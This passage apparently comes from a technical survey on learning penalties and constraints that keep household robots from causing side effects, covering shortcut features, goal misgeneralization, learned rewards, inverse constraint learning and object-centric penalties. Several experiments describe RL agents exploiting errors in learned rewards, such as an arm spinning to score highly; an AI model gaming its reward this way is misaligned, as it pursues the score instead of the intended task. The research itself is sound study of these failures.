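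The explanation is that yellow is high in both the red and green channels of an image, so an agent can find a yellow line through either, and training settles on one arbitrarily. An agent that uses the green channel will respond to a green line much as it does to a yellow one, so it appears to generalise by shape. On a black background, the agents divided about evenly between a red line and a green line, and that choice accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. In a rare exception, one of 512 agents trained on a white line strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line while still navigating well.

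The properties in a designer's grid may not match the ones a network uses. A network that seems to penalise blue things may respond to a high value in the blue channel, which white china also has. It would help to train the same penalty with several seeds and compare the predictions for unlabelled objects. Disagreement shows that the labels did not determine which property the network learns, but agreement is weaker evidence that they did, because all the runs may share a bias.

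### Position and object identity

Position is also often an easy shortcut. In the video game CoinRun, the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin after training, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

Varying the position helps, but some tasks need more variation than others. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level found coins in any position, according to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). In the maze, though, agents kept using location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region. Moving the vase along the hall table may therefore not be enough.

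One training run can produce two different shortcuts. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which predicted its future reward. The critic's predictions were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases, leaving the area where the critic predicted the most reward. A learned penalty is more like the critic, so if a separate network chooses the robot's actions, watching the robot may not reveal which property the penalty tracks.

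A learner can also respond to what an object is instead of why it matters. In another of these experiments, agents earned reward by opening chests with keys. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. On the hall table, a learner taking the same shortcut would penalise damage to anything that is a vase, cup or bowl. That rule works for a new vase, but it misses a glass lamp and needlessly covers a plastic cup.

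### Measuring feature strengths

The May 2026 study by Brown and Young measured these tendencies across many training histories. It trained agents with one of 12 coloured shapes as the goal, or with two in succession, and tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. The choices were fairly consistent, and one score per object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 90% of the held-out pairs where the agent had a clear preference.

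Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the yellow-gem result, but the preference depended on the particular shape and colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses, whereas the one trained on a red diamond favoured red objects. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Brown and Young explain these choices with a model of the same form as the linear example. It gives each feature a fitted strength, and training on one object raises the value of another according to the strengths of the features they share, with some spillover between different features. If values start at zero, the fitted strengths imply that an agent trained on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond about 29%. With 57 parameters for 298 agents, the model predicted the favoured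 object in 88% of clear-cut pairs. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of two-stage agents reasonably well.

This suggests that a designer could measure feature strengths on a few simple objects and use them to predict which property the learner will pick on others. But the designer would have to measure those strengths with their own camera and network, since the study used one network design, one training algorithm and one seed per agent. Red and blue also occupied one channel each, so the study could not encounter the ambiguity of yellow, which occupies both the red and green channels.

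In Brown and Young's agents, features from the first training stage kept some of their value after the second. When both goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger and the agent learned less about the new feature. Corrections added later to a learned penalty may therefore leave the old shortcut in place. Suppose a designer trains the linear model on the hall table, with blueness encoded as 3, and then on the green glass alone. The weight on fragility rises to 10 and the other weights don't change. The penalty for the blue cushion is still 7.5, and the penalty for the vase is now 19.2. Training on all the labels together from the start brings the cushion's penalty down to zero. Training order explained only a small part of the variation between the agents, but retraining on the full set of labels is an easy precaution.

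### Learned rewards with high test accuracy

Tien and colleagues were the first to systematically study this problem for rewards learned from preferences. Besides the feeding robot, whose reward tracked the signed distance to the mouth, they tested a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and a robot that scratches an itch. A program with access to the true reward supplied the comparisons, so human error did not affect these results.

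| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward performed poorly, yet it scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward. The fault therefore lay in the learned reward, not in the later training. The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Speed and high reward were slightly correlated in the training data, so the learned reward rose a little with speed, and the arm could score very highly by spinning faster than it ever had in the data. The scratching robot flailed because its learned reward put too much weight on the movement of two joints. That reward also tracked a signed distance.

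Removing inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, drastically improved results on Reacher. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the signed distance came from an input that did matter. Similarly, removing colour and place from the hall-table data might not be enough if fragility enters as a raw measurement, such as the thickness of an object's wall, and the model extends the trend too far.

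Tien and colleagues also simulated people who make mistakes or skip comparisons. The policies became much worse, but test accuracy stayed high, and for two of the four kinds of noise it was at least as high as without noise. Hiding relevant information did even more damage. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time instead of 97%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time. A penalty learned from images that don't distinguish ceramic from plastic could fail for the same reason, even if the robot can steer around both.

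The learned reward was roughly right in one further task, a simulated runner called Half Cheetah, once it had 7,140 comparisons. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the input contained directly. The scratching robot succeeded only about 1% of the time even as the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, but it improved greatly when its reward model received an extra input showing whether it had completed a scratch. Making the intended property easy to extract may therefore help more than adding comparisons.

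### Whether a penalty fails in the same way

An agent that optimises a learned function compares many actions and takes the one with the best predicted score. Among equally good actions, it takes the one whose prediction errs most in that action's favour. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes this selection effect from meeting an unfamiliar state, because the search steers the agent towards prediction errors. The effect explains how the Reacher arm reached speeds that its training data didn't cover.

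Avoiding penalties doesn't protect an agent from prediction errors, because it will favour actions whose penalties are underestimated. If five routes would each do 5 points of damage and the model predicts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the robot takes the route with a prediction of 3. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) reports that several methods consistently underestimated long-run penalties during training. Their update rule uses the lowest predicted penalty among the next actions, so it carries underestimates into the new prediction.

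A penalty usually can't go below zero, which limits the search for errors to exploit. The arm could always gain more reward by spinning faster, but a robot on a route with no predicted penalty can't gain any more from the penalty's errors. The designer has to enforce this limit, because a weighted sum can go negative and reward the robot for breaking things.

Errors in the other direction keep the agent away from harmless things. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), a network learned safety margins only from the part of a workspace to the left of an obstacle. The agent stalled in front of regions that the network wrongly treated as unsafe, and never reached its goal on the other side. Such errors tend to last because an agent that never goes near the blue cushion never gets the label that would correct its penalty, whereas a missed glass is noticed when it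 breaks.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes a method that errs only on the side of caution. An evaluator marks a whole stretch of behaviour as unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe, so some safe states get the wrong label but no unsafe state does. In one driving task, the agent broke the safety rule in only 0.5% of steps and earned a return of 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best agent trained on the true cost. But the guarantee requires feedback on every state, and unfamiliar objects are the cases without feedback. Chirra and colleagues expect errors on novel states and ask the evaluator about them.

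There is some evidence that missed penalties harm learning more than excess ones. The nearest equivalent to a missed penalty is a reward the agent didn't earn. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) found that unearned rewards hurt learning much more than withheld ones, and *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found the same with the total amount of error held equal. But in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), swapping error rates of 5% and 50% between the two kinds of error hardly changed the scores (0.896 and 0.878), and the paper concludes that such differences don't establish a general rule.

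These experiments mostly used random errors, but a shortcut produces systematic ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared automatic checkers that accepted wrong answers on both sides of the right one with checkers that accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checkers accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet training on them gave worse results. A penalty based on blueness is similarly one-sided, because it is too low for damage to every fragile thing that isn't blue. Its average error therefore poorly predicts the damage the robot will do.

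## Penalties inferred from demonstrations

A person can show a robot what to avoid by doing the task carefully, without labeling any damage. Suppose a person carries laundry from the front door to the bedroom. The fastest route takes 20 seconds but would bump the hall table and knock the vase off, so the person takes a 24-second route instead. *Inverse constraint learning* infers from this detour that something on the faster route is forbidden. The method needs to be given the task reward so that it can compute what an agent that maximized only this reward would have done. It then marks as possibly forbidden the states that such an agent would visit but the person didn't.

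A plan must satisfy a *constraint*, whereas an agent can trade off a penalty against its task. The two are close in practice because constraints are often enforced by subtracting a multiple of the violation from the reward and raising the multiple until the agent complies. Inverse constraint learning is meant to forbid only those departures from the demonstrator's actions that would have earned more reward. The 2022 side-effect study also used demonstrations, but it marked every departure as harmful.

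### The alternating procedure

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the problem as a game between an agent and a constraint. Their motivating example is a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. For a single task, the procedure is:

1. Start with a constraint c, for example one that allows everything.
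2. Train an agent to earn as much task reward as it can while keeping its total cost under c no higher than the expert's.
3. Compare the states visited by the agents from all rounds so far with the states the expert visited. Choose the c that makes J(agents, c) − J(expert, c) as large as possible, where J is the expected total cost. In practice, this means training a classifier to tell the agents' states from the expert's.
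4. Return to step 2 with the new constraint. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the constraint that does best on validation data.

In the hall, the first agent drives into the table, and the classifier penalizes those states heavily. If the second agent squeezes past the table on the other side and knocks off a cup, the next constraint covers that side too.

Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, one of the constraints yields an agent that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is nearly as safe. They don't guarantee that this constraint is the true one, because two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits fit the demonstrations equally well. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the method recovered a speed limit and a boundary line. But the learned constraint received only the robot's speed in one case and only its position in the other,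 so the designers had again chosen the relevant feature.

### Demonstrations of several tasks

Training usually rewards agents slightly for acting at random, so they wander into every state they can reach. An expert's demonstrations of one task cover few of those states, and the learner can end up forbidding all the others. Demonstrations of other tasks reduce this problem by showing that more states are permitted.

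Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze whose walls the robot could pass through with a penalty. When trained on one task, the constraint network learned walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and taking their average or maximum also failed. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks roughly recovered the maze.

Full recovery is much harder to guarantee. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which would be 900 for a grid of 225 cells with four moves. They consider full recovery too strong a goal, and show that an agent that learns from enough randomly drawn tasks is, on average, nearly as safe as the expert on new tasks from the same source.

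Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, counted how many sets of forbidden grid cells were consistent with a few demonstrations. The grid had 25 cells, so there were 2^25, or about 34 million, possible sets. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256, and treating every route that was better than a demonstrated one under the task's objective as unsafe reduced them to 3. No further task could distinguish the last three, because no better route passed through just one of the two uncertain cells.

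Chou and colleagues also prove that demonstrations can establish with certainty only the part of a forbidden region within one step of its boundary. Any path to the middle crosses this outer part first, so an unsafe path doesn't prove that the middle is unsafe. A person's detours can therefore show where the forbidden area around the hall table begins, but not whether the table or the vase on it is the reason.

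### The backward reachable tube

Even demonstrations that cover every safe state leave a further ambiguity. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sets of states. The *failure set* contains the states where the harm has already happened, such as the robot touching the vase. The *backward reachable tube* contains the failure set and every state from which the robot can no longer guarantee avoiding failure. The definition assumes the worst case for any disturbance, such as wind or a slippery floor.

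Suppose two robots drive straight at the vase down a hall too narrow to turn in. One brakes at 2 m/s² and the other at 0.25 m/s². A robot moving at speed v with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it is in its tube whenever the vase is closer than that.

| Speed | Tube of the quick robot | Tube of the slow robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | closer than 6 cm | closer than 50 cm |
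| 1 m/s | closer than 25 cm | closer than 2 m |

Both robots have the same failure set, but an observer can't tell from a demonstration whether the expert is avoiding that set or the tube. An expert that never fails must also stay out of its tube, since it could not be sure of getting out, and staying out of the tube prevents failure because the tube includes the failure set. The two constraints therefore permit the same best policies.

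Qadri and colleagues then prove that an ideal learner picks the tube. They assume that the unconstrained agent visits every state and that the expert visits every state outside its tube. The best classifier gives state s a score of log(ρ_agent(s)/ρ_expert(s)), where ρ measures how often each visits s. This score is infinite in the states the expert never visits, and under these assumptions those states are exactly the tube.

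Qadri and colleagues used two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. Both had a built-in forward speed of 0.6, and a disturbance could push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5, and the other by up to 0.7. At full reverse, the agile car backs away from the obstacle at 0.9, faster than the disturbance pushes it, while the less agile car backs away at only 0.1. They collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, ran the learning procedure for five rounds, and computed the true tubes separately. The learned constraints looked much like the tubes, and the less agile car's constraint was larger. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to places with few demonstrations.

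This test used only one obstacle and one kind of vehicle, but the proof doesn't depend on it. The effect is easy to miss because many earlier studies used agile robots, whose tube is almost the same as the failure set. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) includes a robot that can stop at once, for which the two sets coincide. Even for this robot, the learned constraint also covered open ground far from the obstacle, where the expert hadn't been.

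A tube is useful to the robot that produced it because it gives a warning while there is still time to act. Yang and Sibai used learned constraints to label data for a safety filter, which corrects a robot's actions when they would lead to failure. A simulated car with this filter collided in 1.8% of runs, compared with 0.3% when the filter learned from true labels. For a flying robot, the rates were 17.1% and 1.5%.

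### Moving the constraint to another robot

If the quick robot inherits the slow robot's constraint, it has to treat a vase 1.5 metres away as too close when moving at 1 m/s, although it could stop in 25 centimetres. It will take needless detours, and if every route passes that close to a vase, it may find no permitted plan.

Transferring a constraint from the quick robot to the slow one works better. The quick robot's constraint is almost the failure set, and the slow robot can work out its own stopping distance if it plans far enough ahead with an accurate model of its brakes. If it checked only its next state, it would brake too late to avoid the vase. This transfer causes no excess caution if the second robot can do only things that the first can also do. Any path that keeps the second robot safe is then open to the first as well, so it lies outside the first robot's tube. Qadri and colleagues,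 however, expect excess caution even when a constraint passes from a moderately agile robot to a less agile one.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which a constraint transfers better than a penalty, because the constraint rules out a state under any dynamics and reward, whereas other rewards may outweigh a penalty. This holds once the constraint is fixed. However, the constraint a learner infers, which is the subject of Qadri and colleagues' result, does depend on the dynamics.

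As a remedy, they propose collecting demonstrations under varied dynamics, learning a constraint from each set, and taking the minimum. The result forbids only states that every learned constraint forbids, so it approximates the failure set. They haven't tested this. In the hall, adding the slow robot's demonstrations to the quick one's would gain nothing, because the quick robot's tube lies inside the slow one's. The method needs robots with different strengths, such as one that brakes well and one that turns well. Each constraint must also be reliable, because the result allows any dangerous state that even one of them wrongly allows.

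The closest recent evidence concerns rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on earlier findings that rewards transfer when the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Its method first cycles through the available dynamics, then collects demonstrations under those that would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. This method needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transfers.

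Qadri and colleagues also suggest using features that don't depend on the robot's dynamics. "The vase is broken" means the same thing for both robots, unlike "one metre away at 1 m/s".

### Constraints written as logical rules

Some constraints depend on the order of events. For example, a robot must not let go of a vase until the vase is on a surface. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such rules in *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

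Their method also alternates between training the agent and updating the constraint, but it uses a genetic algorithm to find the constraint. The algorithm starts with short rules about single measurements, then recombines and alters the best ones. A rule's score is the share of the agents' runs that it rejects, but the score falls to zero if the rule rejects any expert run. Longer rules lose points.

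In one task, a gripper had to push a peg into a shallow hole while keeping the peg in contact with the hole. The 100 demonstrations used holes tilted by at most 10°. Cho and colleagues then trained new policies under the learned rules for holes tilted by 45° and 90° in either direction. In simulation, 63.3% of runs broke the true rule at some point, though usually only slightly. Some of these violations occurred because the policies didn't always obey the learned rule. Among runs that fully obeyed one of the learned rules, 11.2% broke the true one. A real robot arm inserted the peg at 90°, 60° and −25° after up to four hours of training for each hole.

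The rules carried over largely because they used measurements that mean the same at any tilt. The input gave the peg's position and angle relative to the hole, and the distance between them. Tilt was also an input, but the search started from rules about only some of the inputs, so the result doesn't show that the learner would have rejected tilt as a spurious feature without help.

### Imagined violations

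The alternating procedure lets agents try forbidden behaviour, which is acceptable in a simulator but not where it could break real vases. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn from safe demonstrations alone. They fit a model of the robot's dynamics to the demonstrations, then randomly vary the expert's actions over short stretches. The method treats a variation as a violation if the model predicts that it would earn more reward than the expert's actions. This inference is valid if the expert was optimal and the model is accurate, because the expert would have chosen the variation had it been allowed.

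The method also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe an optimum under constraints. Roughly, if the expert could gain reward by going a little further but doesn't, a constraint must be stopping it there. Both parts were necessary. With imagined violations alone, the learned constraint rejected every recorded step in the test data for all five simulated walking and running tasks, and with the optimality conditions alone, it was too permissive in four.

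In four mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.707 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method that also received possibly unsafe recordings. In the walking and running tasks, the number of violations fell by 34.6% to 96.8% relative to that method. (The final policies in those tasks did train on recordings that included violations, after the learned constraint had filtered them.)

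These results address the problem of collecting unsafe data, but not the dependence on one robot's dynamics, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test any others. The training may also produce something like a tube. In one task, none of the imagined runs broke the constraint at the first step, but 83% did at the last. Because the method raises the average cost of a whole run, it also raises the cost of the states that lead up to the violation.

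### Why the expert kept away

The methods above attribute the expert's detours to a shared constraint, but a detour can have other causes, such as the expert's own physical limits. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) describes a method for inferring such limits so that a helper robot can carry an object with a partner whose joints have restricted positions or speeds. A learner that expects hazards in the house could see an expert with a stiff shoulder avoid a shelf and wrongly infer that the shelf is forbidden.

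The assumed reward may also be wrong. If the person with the laundry prefers walking on carpet, a learner that assumes only time matters will infer a constraint against walking on the bare floor. Yang and Sibai note that their learned constraint becomes too restrictive when the expert departs from the assumed controller for reasons other than safety. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward in one running task with a learned approximation, violations rose from 54 to 134 per thousand steps. Training the approximation to match the true reward's slopes as well as its values reduced violations to 51, but this requires knowing the true reward.

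If the reward is right and the expert is optimal, the four-second detour shows that the person would give up at least four seconds to avoid something on the shorter route. This sets a minimum for the penalty but no maximum. The detour also doesn't show whether the person was avoiding the vase because of its fragility, colour, owner or location. Objects that the person touches or pushes aside help narrow this down, because they serve as unpenalised examples. But people choose their errands to get the housework done, and the fastest route may never pass an object that would separate fragility from the other properties.

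## Writing the penalty over objects instead of places or pixels

Labels and demonstrations often leave open whether the penalty should depend on an object's location. A designer can rule this out before training by choosing a form of penalty that excludes location. The form also affects how the penalty applies to a second vase, or to a glass the robot has never seen.

### Three formulas

The simplest form is a table of places:

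P_place(s, a) = T[c(s, a)]

Here c(s, a) is the cell of the floor plan where action a has its effect, and T stores one number per cell. After the four labels from the hall-table example, T holds 10 for the hall table and 0 for the patch of floor where the ball lay. We assume cells without a label stay at 0.

A second form is a function of the whole camera image I:

P_image(s, a) = f(I, a)

Usually f is a neural network. Even a small colour image of 64×64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, so f can depend on the vase, the table under it, the wallpaper or the light.

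An *object-centric penalty* is computed from the properties of each affected object and then combined over objects, most simply by adding:

P_object(s, a) = Σ g(xᵢ), summed over the objects i in A(s, a)

A(s, a) is the set of objects that the action disturbs, xᵢ lists the properties of object i, and g is the same function for every object. Suppose xᵢ includes fragility, Ana's ownership and blueness, but not place. If g is a weighted sum with the smallest weights that fit the labels, each property gets a weight of 10/3.

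The three forms then make these predictions:

| What the robot knocks over | What the person means | Table of places | Function of the image | Sum over objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vase, now in the kitchen | 10 | 0 | 0 if f relies on the hall table, 10 if on blueness | 10 |
| The vase and an identical one beside it | 20 | 10 | 10 if f relies on the hall table, perhaps more if on blueness | 20 |
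| A clear wine glass in the kitchen, not Ana's | 10 | 0 | 0 in both cases | 3.33 |

The table of places still gives a penalty of 10 for bumping the empty spot where the vase used to stand. The image column is vague because the formula for f barely limits what the network can learn.

### What a shared function transfers

The object-centric penalty carries over to the kitchen because the input to g doesn't include the object's location. If the designer had kept "on the hall table" as a fourth column, each weight would be 2.5 and the vase would have a penalty of only 7.5 in the kitchen. So the designer has to both divide the scene into objects and leave location out of each object's description.

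Sharing g also reduces the number of labels needed. On the box-pushing grid, a table of places has 225 entries, and labeling one entry changes none of the others. Three yes-or-no properties distinguish only eight types of object, and labeling one of Ana's blue vases sets the penalty for every object of that type, wherever it stands.

The penalty transfers to different numbers of objects because it sums over them, which assumes that harms add up. This seems right for two vases but less plausible for a dinner set, where the person may mind the first broken plate more than the second. A plain sum also can't represent harm that depends on relations between objects.

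In *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks*, Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues (2022) tested a similar sum in a policy. They trained a simulated three-fingered robot to move one of three cubes to a goal while the other two served as distractors. The policy applied the same function to each object paired with the goal and added up the results. It could still do the task when the number of cubes changed, whereas policies built on attention, the more common design, typically failed. The robot received the true positions of the cubes, so the experiment didn't test vision.

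In that design, Mambelli and colleagues normalise the sum so that its scale stays the same for any number of objects. This helps a policy for which extra cubes are irrelevant, but it would be a mistake in a penalty, because it could penalise two broken vases the same as one.

Writing the penalty over objects does not favour fragility over colour. Each label from the hall table concerns one object, so the sum has one term, and fitting g is the same regression as before without the column for place. Dropping that column raises the penalty for the clear glass from 2.5 to 3.33, but it raises the penalty for a harmless blue cushion by the same amount.

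Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) showed this problem in a learned object-based model in *Right for the Right Concept*. Their dataset, CLEVR-Hans, contains images of several coloured shapes. In their illustration, an image belongs to a class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but every large cube in the training images of that class is grey. Their model converts each image into a list of objects with attributes and then classifies the list, but it still learned to use confounding attributes like this one. Removing the background can't help, because the grey colour and the cube occupy the same pixels.

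*Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) used the same dataset and also extracted objects and their attributes, but it was given the correct classification rules as logic programs, and the confounding did little damage. The comparison suggests that the weak point was learning the rule, which corresponds to g, more than perceiving the objects.

### Getting objects out of an image

A household robot has to find the objects before it can add up their penalties. An object *detector* draws boxes around objects and names them from a fixed list. *Deep Object-Centric Representations for Generalizable Robot Learning* (Devin, Abbeel and colleagues, 2017) gives examples of how such a list can fail. A standard detector didn't distinguish cups from mugs, labelled a dustpan as a spoon, and gave limes no label because its training data had no category for them. The paper's own system used only the earlier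 stage of a detector, which proposes regions that might contain an object without naming them.

*Segmentation* models outline each object pixel by pixel, and many of them also work without a list of names. *Slot-based* models learn to divide up a scene without labels. A slot is a vector meant to describe one object, and the designer sets the number of slots, often between 7 and 10. The model splits the image into patches and computes how well each patch matches each slot. It turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 across the slots for each patch, so a larger weight for one slot leaves less for the others. Each slot is then updated using the average of the patches, weighted by its share of each, and the process repeats a few times. The model is trained to reconstruct the image, or features of it, from the slots alone.

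*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that segmentation models were much better at discovering objects than recent slot-based models, even without extra training. It also used the segmentation models' outlines to cut objects out before classifying them, which removes misleading backgrounds. A designer who only needs a list of objects would probably do better to start with a segmentation model.

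Errors at this stage directly affect the penalty. If the robot fails to detect the vase, the sum has no term for it and the predicted penalty is 0. If one slot blends the vase with a dishcloth in equal parts, a linear g gives 5 instead of 10. If the model splits the vase into a neck and a body, and both parts look like Ana's blue glass, the penalty is 20.

Missed objects are the most serious of these errors, because replanning steers the robot towards them. Suppose ten equally fast routes each run into one glass, and the robot detects each glass independently with a probability of 95%. About 40% of the time, it will miss at least one glass and choose a route that wrongly appears clear. A designer could reduce this risk by assigning a default penalty to any solid region that matches no known object, though the robot would then take more detours.

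### Experiments with unfamiliar combinations and scenes

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) compared slots with ordinary image features in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* In one of their three artificial worlds, objects differ in shape, size and material, which gives 192 possible objects. They held out 20% of these for testing and trained on images containing 80%, 40% or 20% of the total. Every property in the test had appeared in training, but not in the same combination, much as a robot might have been trained on glass things and green things but no green glass.

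The models answered questions about the images. One version received 256 feature vectors per image from a pretrained network called DINOv2, and the other received seven slots computed from the same features. A small or a larger network then produced the answer. The percentages of correct answers on the held-out objects were:

| Share of objects in training | Small network, features | Small network, slots | Larger network, features | Larger network, slots |
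|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots helped a lot when the answering network was small. With the larger network, they were slightly worse on the most varied training set and no better on the least varied one. In the other two worlds, the differences for DINOv2 were smaller, between −3.5 and +1.6 percentage points. Slots also did better with fewer training images, which is closer to the situation of someone with only a few labels.

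Kapl and colleagues also trained a model on the true properties of every object instead of images. It answered almost perfectly on the held-out objects after training on 80% of the combinations, but struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on 20%. So even a perfect list of objects and properties doesn't guarantee that a learner will handle a new combination correctly.

The variety of objects mattered more than the number of images. Nearly all the models did at least as well with about 16,000 images of the most varied objects as with all 40,000 images in the middle set. This is another reason to label new combinations of properties when training a penalty. But even the hardest training set contained far more varied combinations than the hall table.

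Robots provide more realistic tests. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) trained a real robot arm on four tasks, such as putting cans in a bin, with 50 demonstrations of each, then added unfamiliar objects to the scene or changed its textures. A policy using slots pretrained on robot videos succeeded in 41% of attempts under these changes, down from 56% in the original scenes. The best policy without slots succeeded in 12% of attempts under the same changes. Some of that advantage may come from the robot videos. In the closest comparison, slots built on a frozen DINOv2 network without robot videos succeeded in 28% of attempts, and features taken directly from the same network succeeded in 7%.

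In simulation, the same slots did worse than DINOv2 features when unfamiliar objects appeared (21% against 39%), although they did better under new textures and lighting. The cause was *slot merging*, in which features of an unfamiliar object end up in the slot for the target or the gripper. Chapin and colleagues varied the number of slots in the version pretrained on robot videos. With 4 slots, success among unfamiliar objects fell to 34%, and with 20 it reached 60%. But success in the original scenes fell from 76% with 10 slots to about 61% with more, probably because the extra slots split familiar objects into parts.

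They also tried a segmentation model combined with DINOv2, but the policy failed to learn the tasks. This is weak evidence against segmentation because the policy received each object's appearance but not its position. The outlines were also unstable from one video frame to the next. That would matter for a penalty because a glass could briefly drop out of the sum while the robot plans its route.

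An earlier study by the same group, *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2025), found a similar pattern when a simulated robot had to push a red cube to a target among distractors. When the distractors had colours not seen in training, success fell from 88% to 26% with R3M, which summarises the image in a single vector, and from 69% to 55% with slots. Only the slot-based policy ever succeeded at picking up the cube, and every policy failed at dropping it into a bin. The slot model had trained on images of these tasks whereas R3M had not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slots.

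Both robot studies mainly tested whether a policy could ignore unfamiliar objects. A penalty has to evaluate them, which is harder. Slot merging would also be more damaging for a penalty, because the unfamiliar glass is the object that loses its separate slot. The target cube in the 2025 experiment was always red, so the experiment couldn't show whether the policy identified it by colour or by shape.

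Removing the background also takes away information that helps when an object is hard to make out, as a glass might be in a dim kitchen. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, trained 170 image classifiers on each of two datasets and tested them on objects against the wrong background and on blurred or otherwise degraded objects against their usual background. Classifiers that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.88. A reasonable design would let the robot use the surroundings to recognise the glass, but pass only the glass's own properties to g.

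### Whitelisting changes of class

Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), proposed an object-based penalty that needs no examples of harm. The designer lists a few permitted changes, and the agent pays a penalty for all others. The agent keeps a probability for each class that an object might belong to, such as 0.9 for "vase" and 0.1 for "jug". When its action shifts probability from one class to another, it pays in proportion to the amount shifted, unless that change is on the list:

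P_white = Σᵢ Σ mᵢ(b → c), summed over changes b → c that are not on the list

Here mᵢ(b → c) is the probability mass that moves from class b to class c for object i. The agent can learn the list from videos of acceptable changes, such as a dirty plate becoming a clean one. The list is directional, so permission to clean plates doesn't include permission to dirty them.

This reverses the usual direction of generalisation, since the agent protects an unfamiliar glass by default, provided that it notices the glass turning into something else. A missing example makes the agent too cautious instead of causing damage. In 100 random grid worlds of up to 5×5 cells, an ordinary agent broke over 80 objects, while the whitelisting agent completed every level without breaking any at reasonable levels of noise in its class probabilities. However, the simulation supplied the object classes, so this success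 depended on those classes being correct.

TurnTrout explicitly assumes that the world divides into discrete objects, that the object classes capture the vast majority of harmful changes at least indirectly, and that the classes stay fixed. If the agent starts classifying a tiled floor as separate tiles, pulling up the floor may no longer count as a change.

Suppose the class "cup" includes both ceramic and plastic cups. A dropped plastic cup remains a cup and a dropped ceramic one becomes shards, so a robot that can predict the outcome will still expect a penalty only for dropping the ceramic one. But if the robot predicts from the class alone, and half the cups it has seen fall have broken, it will expect half the full penalty for dropping either kind. It will then be too careful with plastic cups and not careful enough with ceramic ones.

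If an example video shows someone cutting up plastic cups for recycling, "cup to pieces" goes on the whitelist, and the robot can then smash a ceramic cup without penalty. The penalty also misses damage that doesn't change an object's class, so the robot can crack a vase as long as it still classifies it as a vase. TurnTrout gives the example of passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, which destroys the data, but the object is still a hard drive.

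Finer classes would separate ceramic from plastic, but they would also lengthen the list of changes. A commenter on the post observed that permission to repaint tiles would require an entry for each change from one colour to another, or 90 entries for ten colours. If the agent generalised across colours instead, it might also generalise from turning a red traffic light green to turning a green one red. TurnTrout agreed that there was no obvious way to get the first kind of generalisation without the second.

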